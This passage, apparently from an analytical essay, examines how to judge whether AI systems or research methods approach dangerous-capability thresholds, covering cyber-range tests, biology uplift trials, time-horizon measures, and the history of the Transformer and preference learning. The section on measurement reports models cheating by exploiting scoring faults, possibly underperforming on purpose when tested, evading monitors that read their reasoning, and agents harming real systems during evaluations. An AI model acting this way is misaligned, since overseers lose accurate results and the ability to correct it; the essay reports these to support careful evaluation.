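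Models have reached some of the thresholds for other dangers but not all of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for these models (the document on their tests and safeguards). OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the higher of which concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it judged that its model had reached only the lower one.

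These definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's wording does not specify how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a hardened one must be, and the company that built the model decides whether it qualifies. Outsiders also can't always see the evidence. Anthropic has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. From August to October 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal data. They estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, based on their report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

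Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics also question METR's independence, since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work. So for this threshold the public has to rely on people who have seen the data, and they describe their own estimate as very uncertain.

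### Cyberattacks

The public evidence is much better for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs against a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

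Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions had been equally good at the company network, the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The industrial result is better evidence of an improvement. A score of 3 in 10 was already worrying, because an attacker can often try again. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). An attempt that alerts the defenders sets the attacker back more, but this network had weak defences.

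AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route through the network. It gave each model a computer with network access but no login details, and asked the model to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the main administrator's account in the research section.

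AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of the newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one further run to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

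The result has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the range had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The range also lacked real users and cloud services, which most companies have. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

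In Zero Energy, the models attacked a hardened network with only a general goal. This seems close to the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition, although nobody was defending the network. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical before AISI published, and results on the range separate the two models in the same way. So OpenAI's rating now has some support from tests it did not run.

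Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better idea of how much the models could still improve on the hardest tasks. Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave the models challenges, graded by difficulty, on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is the kind of graded test that Clymer and colleagues wanted. GPT-6 Astra evidently still falls some way short of the hardest attacks in the set. But both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the evaluators' difficulty ratings don't closely match how hard the challenges are for the models. Someone who had seen only the medium score might have wrongly assumed that the models would do worse on the hard challenges.

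### Biological weapons

Biology is harder to test because knowing what to do is only part of the work. Models can do very well on written questions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, reports that models have surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). But a novice using such a model may still contaminate samples or misjudge a step that an experienced technician would do by feel.

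An uplift study tries to measure a model's practical effect by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. In the one randomised trial of this kind in a working laboratory, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks. Some of the novices could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

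The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, because far more than four novices would have finished if models had let most of them do this work. But it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so AI help could have almost doubled the completion rate. The participants also used mid-2025 models, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

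The trial provides little evidence about trained people, who can already do the laboratory work and might need a model for something else. A developer could reasonably conclude from it that novices were not yet dangerous with the models of mid-2025. Applying that conclusion to a model released a year later would require assuming that progress since then had not eliminated the margin.

### Working alone, and the time horizon

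Loss of control and the automation of AI research both require systems that can work for a long time without help. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks.

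The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. If t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and p is its chance of success, the assumption is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

where β describes how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The horizon is therefore a length of human work, and the model itself may take much more or less time.

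A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model is reliable on shorter tasks. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that β is 1. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 10 hours, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. Whether this unreliability is reassuring depends on the harm. A 50% success rate would be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but a system trying to escape its developer's control might be caught the first time it failed.

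METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and became too short to measure the best models (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one working week, and that it is still doubling every few months.

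The update also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. A Russian summary of OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work would therefore be a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues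 from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what models can do in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, because staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, so no single horizon describes how well agents do across all of it.

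Naam is probably right that people shouldn't use METR's figure to predict when a model could replace a researcher. But the figure may be a better guide to some dangers than to office work. Models do best when they can check whether they have succeeded, and an attacker trying to recover a password can tell whether it works. The Zero Energy results fit this explanation. A model may therefore be much closer to a cyber threshold than its performance as an employee suggests.

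Even on METR's own tasks, equal increases in the time horizon do not mean equal progress towards danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

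### How measurement goes wrong

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look further from a threshold than it is. In Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded more than half of the successful runs as failures. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on its results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has reported.

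Further training does not remove the problem. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on human demonstrations, but a model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators never used, or the examples might be too few or too similar. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen useful behaviour that the model happens to try.

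Tests can also be too easy. When a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, evaluators learn that it can pass the test, but not how much harder a test it could have passed. Harder tests take a lot of work to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work before evaluators ran a single model. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy suggests that even specialists can build a test that lasts much less time than they expect.

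Some models cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program to get credit for work they haven't done. METR found many cases of cheating when it evaluated GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Counting these cases as successes overstates the model's ability at the intended task, but counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have done the task honestly if it had needed to. A model that finds an unexpected way around a scoring program has also shown an ability that may matter for cybersecurity, though the test wasn't designed to measure it.

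A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly is more worrying. METR had AI systems review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. Such a check works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken the case for relying on the check used on earlier models, though they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra hid any capability. The Singapore Consensus describes this kind of behaviour as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

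Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, AI agents at several organisations acted against real people or systems during evaluations in ways their operators had not intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its security, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Even a well-run test is better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A single successful attack on Zero Energy proves that the model can do it under those conditions. If a model fails ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. More failed runs would lower that figure, but only for the same network, prompt and tools. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can provide complete assurance, because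 people can use general-purpose systems in practically unlimited ways. Failures can still be convincing when they are broad. GPT-2, for example, would fail easy tasks as well as hard ones, under many conditions. The problem is most serious for models that fail narrowly or only some of the time.

Most of these faults, such as weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and plans the red team didn't think of, make a model look safer than it is. Others, such as undetected cheating, a lack of human defenders and tasks that are tidier than real work, make it look more dangerous. The margin should be generous, because a developer who overestimates the distance may release a dangerous model, while one who underestimates it mostly loses time and money.

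### A system that fails at the first requirement

Hardly any of this matters for a present-day, single-task image classifier. The first requirement for breaking into a network was to understand the goal. An ImageNet classifier can only score a photograph against its fixed list of labels, so nobody can even tell it what the goal is. It also can't send a command.

Better elicitation would not change this. There is nothing to prompt, and fine-tuning on more photographs would teach it new categories. Someone could connect it to a program that plans and carries out attacks, but then the other program would be supplying the dangerous capabilities. Nor could the classifier recognise a safety test and decide to fail it. In this case the margin follows from the design of the system, and the assessor doesn't need to run an expensive series of tests to establish it. (A narrow tool can still cause harm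 in other ways, for which the list of requirements would be much shorter.)

An applied researcher can't use the same argument for a tool built on a general-purpose model, since the tool may keep the model's other abilities. A hospital team that fine-tuned such a model to describe medical scans would need to know how far the original model was from the relevant thresholds and whether fine-tuning had removed any safeguards. The whole procedure applies to capability teams at frontier developers, and some of their models already have no margin left in cybersecurity.

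The procedure is least suited to research on general methods. The Atari agents of 2013 would have failed the first requirement, as the classifier does, but testing them could not have shown what their training method would do in other systems. A danger threshold applies to a system that someone can test, so assessing a method requires evidence about what it would add to systems much closer to the threshold.

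## Telling task-specific results from general methods

Machine-learning papers usually report results on a particular task because researchers need a way to score their methods. The task shows where they tested a method, but others may use that method for something quite different. Current language models are built with methods that researchers first tested on photographs, French and German sentences, and Atari games.

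### From photographs to language models

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Its five guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. They had trained a large network on a large collection of labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Other researchers found that much the same method worked for speech, translation and games.

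Simply adding layers to such networks stopped helping after a while. Beyond a certain depth they did worse, even on the photographs they had trained on. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved this with residual networks, in which each block of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and adds it on:

output = x + F(x)

A block that isn't useful can leave its input almost unchanged, so extra blocks do little harm. The team trained a network of 152 layers and won that year's contest.

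The equation has nothing to do with pictures, and it soon turned up in the Transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first Transformer for translation. They put a residual connection around every sub-layer of the network:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

In the Transformer, LayerNorm rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a manageable range. Vaswani and colleagues also used label smoothing, a training trick that stops a network from becoming too sure of its answers. They took it from the paper that introduced Inception-v3, Google's image classifier.

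Developers of language models still use residual connections but have mostly dropped two other borrowed techniques, both used in AlexNet and the first Transformer. One was passing numbers through the function max(0, x), which they have replaced with other functions, and the other was randomly disabling some units during training.

### From translation to language models

Most translation networks before 2017 were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains that words from much earlier in the sentence faded from this summary and had too little influence on the translation. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention, which let the part of the network that produces the translation draw directly on any position in the source sentence.

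Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and removed the recurrence. In their network, each position in a sentence produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares a position's query with the key of every position, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

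Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Dividing by √dₖ stops the comparisons from becoming so large that the network barely learns. In one of the paper's examples, many of the network's attention units had learned to connect the word "making" with "more difficult" later in the sentence.

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, but a Transformer can process all the words in a training sentence at once, which suits graphics chips. The larger of the two main Transformer models trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips and scored 41.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation. That beat Google's 2016 system, which needed far more chips.

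Language models reuse nearly all of this design. Their developers dropped the half of the network that reads the source sentence, kept the half that predicts each piece of text from the ones before it, and trained it on general text. OpenAI's GPT models are built this way. The attention formula needed no change because it works on any sequence of items that can be represented as lists of numbers.

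### From games to language models

Developers of language models took a training method from research on games. The 2013 Atari network estimated how much reward each joystick action would bring. Developers don't train language models in quite that way, but researchers developed a family of related algorithms using the same games. In 2017, John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one called proximal policy optimisation, which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected, and limits how far the network can change in one step. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. The algorithm can treat the next piece of text as an action, just as it treats a joystick move, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

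A conversation has no score, so OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that people were likely to prefer. That method came from games as well. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people choose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. They trained a network to give each clip a reward r, so that the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

matched the choices people made. Agents learned to play several Atari games without seeing the score, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A and B were video clips in these experiments, but they could equally be two summaries or two answers to a question. OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and to general requests soon afterwards.

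Several of these researchers belonged to safety groups. They wanted a way to convey goals that are hard to write down, and the method they developed helped make language models useful to the public. Knowing that a method was developed for safety is therefore no more helpful in judging how widely it applies than knowing which task it was tested on.

Self-play has a more mixed record. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, began with only the rules of Go. It played against itself, searching ahead before each move, and trained its network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had favoured. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Language-model developers now do something similar when they reward a model for answers that can be verified as correct.

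The search has been harder to transfer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it had tried this kind of search for its reasoning model R1 and had trouble making it work at scale, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. Someone who saw AlphaGo succeed might reasonably have expected the search to be the part that mattered most elsewhere.

### Working backwards from finished models

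These histories are hand-picked successes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes a more systematic approach, starting with finished models and tracing their methods back. Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out, along with the earlier models they built on. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used, including network designs, ways of preparing text and ways of spreading the work over many chips. He then added up the training compute of the experiments reported in the original papers and noted what hardware the researchers had used.

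Many of the 36 innovations needed little compute. About half would still have been possible if every project had been limited to GPT-2's training compute, and about half if the limit had been eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also both use byte-pair encoding, which divides text into common fragments. This method came from a 2015 university paper on translating rare words, whose experiments took less than a quarter as much compute as the Transformer paper's.

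The half of the innovations that fit under one limit are not the same as the half that fit under the other. Nine of the 36 took hardly any operations, but most of those were ways to divide training among many chips, which researchers can test only with many chips. One of them needed hardware equivalent to nearly 480 H100s. Going by Barnett's table, only about a third of the innovations clearly fit under both limits.

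The compute used to develop an innovation has also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), leaving out the nine innovations that used a negligible amount. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The price of computing fell much more slowly, so researchers were spending more. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, some 25,000 times as much as the Transformer paper. But innovations vary widely around the trend. Among the 2024 entries, a method for training a model to predict several pieces of text at once took about 140 times as much compute as one for balancing work between parts of a network.

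Barnett acknowledges the limits of his sample. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so the true amounts were higher, though careful researchers might have managed with less. He counted only the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out the earlier work it relied on and later tests at larger scale. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek had produced 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3. He excluded closed models and everything after pretraining, including learning from human preferences.

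For someone assessing a new paper, the main limitation is that every innovation on the list succeeded. Barnett's figures show that a small experiment can produce a method that leading models use years later. They don't show how many small experiments produced nothing of the kind, and that number must be enormous. (He classes only 7 of the 36 as academic, which may partly reflect which research developers notice and cite.)

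### How much a method adds

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more training compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. The Transformer paper gives enough information to calculate this gain for English-to-French translation.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2016, one network | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 6 |
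| Google 2016, several combined | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 48 |
| Transformer, larger model | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

Google's single network used 6 times as much compute as the Transformer and still scored lower, so the Transformer's efficiency gain over it was more than 6-fold. The combined networks came closer to the Transformer's score with 48 times its compute. But combining networks takes a lot of compute for the improvement it brings in translation, and a larger single network might have done as well with less, so the gain could be smaller than 48-fold.

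Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate a gain of 20 to 50 from the same paper. They also compare the Transformer with combined networks, so their range has the same weakness. (They label one of their comparisons English–French, but its figures belong to English–German.)

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied parts of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. They tried different ways of representing word order and rescaling the network's numbers, and different algorithms for adjusting its weights. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. All the improvements together, including the Transformer design itself, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 at this small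 scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7.

The Transformer design behaved differently from the other changes. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs, the most widely used kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. What remained fell with training compute C roughly as

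excess loss = A × C^(−a)

where a was about 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage widens as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain rises roughly as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in that compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. At an excess loss of 3.4 the gain was 7.9, and at 2.5 it was 29.

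A Transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The later changes therefore helped about equally across sizes, but the value of the original design depended on how much compute people used.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Moving to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text for 3.7, and everything else they counted for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88% of the total.

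The better balance came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. By Barnett's estimates, that study took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer paper, which produced the other change.

The figure of 3,360 is extremely uncertain. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and the team extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter lowers the total to about 500 or raises it to about 36,000, depending on the direction, and a less forgiving version of this check would give a wider range. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable because it held in all of these variations. But the team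 didn't test improvements in training data, and LSTMs have been tuned much less at large scale than Transformers. The estimates also stop in 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

Compute-equivalent gain is also limited as a measure because it depends on which old method people choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models whose gain over LSTMs rises about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2. An assessor who wants to know what a paper adds now should compare it with the best current method. The measure also misses changes that make training faster or more stable without reducing the number of operations, and methods such as learning from preferences, which change what a model is useful for.

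### What this means for the argument about distance

Most machine-learning papers do almost nothing to bring dangerous systems closer, because leading developers don't adopt anything from them. Even when these developers do adopt a change, it typically saves less than half of the compute, and part of that saving may disappear when they combine it with other changes.

But this is a poor reason to dismiss research on general methods as a whole, because most of the progress comes from very few papers. These papers may also be hard to recognise. In small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, changes they expected to help mainly at high compute made the smallest models worse, and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A researcher with one machine could honestly report that such a method doesn't work. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods would look harmful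 in any experiment of ordinary size and still improve a very large model.

Results typically support the view that ordinary research is harmless, with rare exceptions that support its critics. An assessor therefore can't rely on the average alone and needs a way to guess which papers might be exceptions.

### Questions an assessor can ask

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a questionnaire that helps with this, which they call an x-risk sheet. They meant it for authors of safety papers, who may make systems generally more capable while trying to make them safer. Several of the questions work for any paper:

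- Does the work advance tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals? The long list of examples includes prediction, classification, efficiency, scalability, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions.
- In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question?
- How might the work hasten general capabilities or the onset of extreme risks?

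For the last question, authors must argue against themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive, which matters because the questions apply to a great deal of research. The 2016 paper on detecting disease in medical scans would get a yes for classification and might well get another for education, since people who read scans have studied for many years. But its system could only look at scans, so the question about people can mislead an assessor in the way that Brooks described.

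An assessor can often judge an applied paper by asking what is new in it. The scan paper used existing kinds of network, so it mostly added knowledge about how well they worked on scans. If the work had required a new way of training networks on very few examples, an assessor would want to know whether that method also worked on an unrelated task. There is little doubt that the work of frontier capability teams applies widely, but outsiders often can't see that work.

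Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring whether a method raises scores that usually rise with general capability, and suggest reward in Atari games and accuracy on ImageNet. Those were reasonable choices for small research systems, but neither would be much use for assessing a modern language model.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a more careful version of this idea to find out whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between them. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, scored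 so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

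Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the top three rows behave like capability benchmarks. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition predicts these results poorly. Their best evidence is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, and another had 95.5%.

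An assessor could use the same test on the benchmark in a new paper. If general capability largely determines scores on that benchmark, a method that raises them might be improving the model in general, or it might help only on that benchmark. The test compares finished models, so it can't show which effect a single method had. The assessor could then apply the method to one model and check whether its scores on unrelated benchmarks also rise.

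Another approach is to judge whole areas of research. In 2020 Andrew Critch, who had recently co-written a research agenda on extreme risks from AI, rated ten areas by how much new contributions would help to prevent such risks. He gave interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable to people) 8 out of 10, fairness 6, training several agents together 2, and learning from preferences 1. He calls the scores entirely subjective. They also measure how helpful an area is, so a low score doesn't mean that the area is close to danger. Robustness to changing conditions, for example, got a 1 partly because companies have strong reasons to work on it anyway.

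His reasons are more useful than the numbers. For each area he asks who is most likely to use the results and for what. He expected companies to use preference learning to release products faster, leaving society less time to agree on rules for powerful systems, and he worried that the field would grow quickly in the 2020s. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about the same area because people prefer more intelligent models, so training on their preferences can make a model more capable in general. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which it trained using preference learning. In this case, thinking about likely users worked better than looking at the Atari games in the original experiments, though two correct warnings don't validate a method of forecasting.

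### The Transformer paper as it looked in 2017

The Transformer paper is a good test of these questions, provided that the assessor uses only what people knew in June 2017.

"Attention Is All You Need" would have counted as work on a usual capability task, because many capability researchers worked on translation. It also served several general goals by making training more efficient, letting researchers use more chips at once, and generating text. The paper described plans to apply the design to images, audio and video. It is less clear whether skill at translation reflects general ability. Good translators tend to be well educated, but the translation systems of the time showed no sign of general ability. An assessor asked to argue against the work could have written that it would make large language models much cheaper to train, which turned out to be true.

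The best evidence that the Transformer could work beyond its first task came from an experiment near the end of the paper. Vaswani and colleagues trained a small Transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with very little adjustment for the new task. Using only 40,000 training sentences, it scored 91.3, just below the best comparable system's 91.7. With millions of additional sentences it scored 92.7, while earlier systems trained in a similar way had reached 92.1. A method that nearly matches specialised systems on a second task without much tuning is probably not specific to the first. Both tasks involved language, though, so the result couldn't show that the design would also work for pictures.

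The size of the Transformer's gain was also a warning sign. It used less than a sixth of the compute of Google's 2016 system, a much larger reduction than that of ConvS2S, another new translation network without recurrence in the same results table. From English to German, ConvS2S did slightly better than Google's system with about 2.4 times less compute, and from English to French it needed about as much compute as Google's.

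Yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this difference. ConvS2S also advanced translation, made training more efficient and generated text, so an assessor would have given it nearly the same answers, yet few people remember it now. If every paper with those answers had received special attention in 2017, a large part of the field would have been under scrutiny. The correlation test wouldn't have helped either, because it requires a collection of general-purpose models to compare, and nobody had one.

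An assessor would also have missed how much the design would gain from scale. "Attention Is All You Need" reported that bigger models were better, and its largest had 213 million parameters. But in one comparison on development data, an eight-layer version scored 25.5 BLEU, slightly below the 25.8 of the standard six-layer version. The paper did not show that the advantage over recurrent networks would keep growing with compute, or that a network of this kind, trained to predict general text, would learn to answer questions and write programs.

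Better experiments might have revealed the growing advantage. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. A team with a similar machine could have trained both designs at a range of small sizes and compared how quickly each improved with size. The team would have needed to know which comparison to make and how to tune each network fairly, which the field took several more years to learn. A comparison at several sizes is still the most useful addition an assessor could ask for, because results at a single size can't show whether a gain is growing. In 2017, it would probably have shown that the Transformer was unusual, but not what people would build with it.

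## Checking for harm that needs no general ability

The premise that only general systems are dangerous is weakest for misuse, because a person decides what the system is used for. A tool that does only one task may already be able to play its part in causing harm, even if it is far from AGI. The best-documented cases come from research on drugs, images of people, and proteins.

### A drug company's experiment

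Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to help design medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked it to give a talk on how someone might misuse this technology. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published an article about this with Fabio Urbina and two colleagues in 2022. His *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the article's first page. They admit that "the thought had never previously struck us", although they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Because they did their research mainly on computers, they had assumed that worries about dangerous chemicals did not apply to them.

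The company's software proposes new molecules and predicts their effects, so that chemists can avoid toxic ones. For the talk, the team used it to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known weapon. The team kept the details of the method out of the article.

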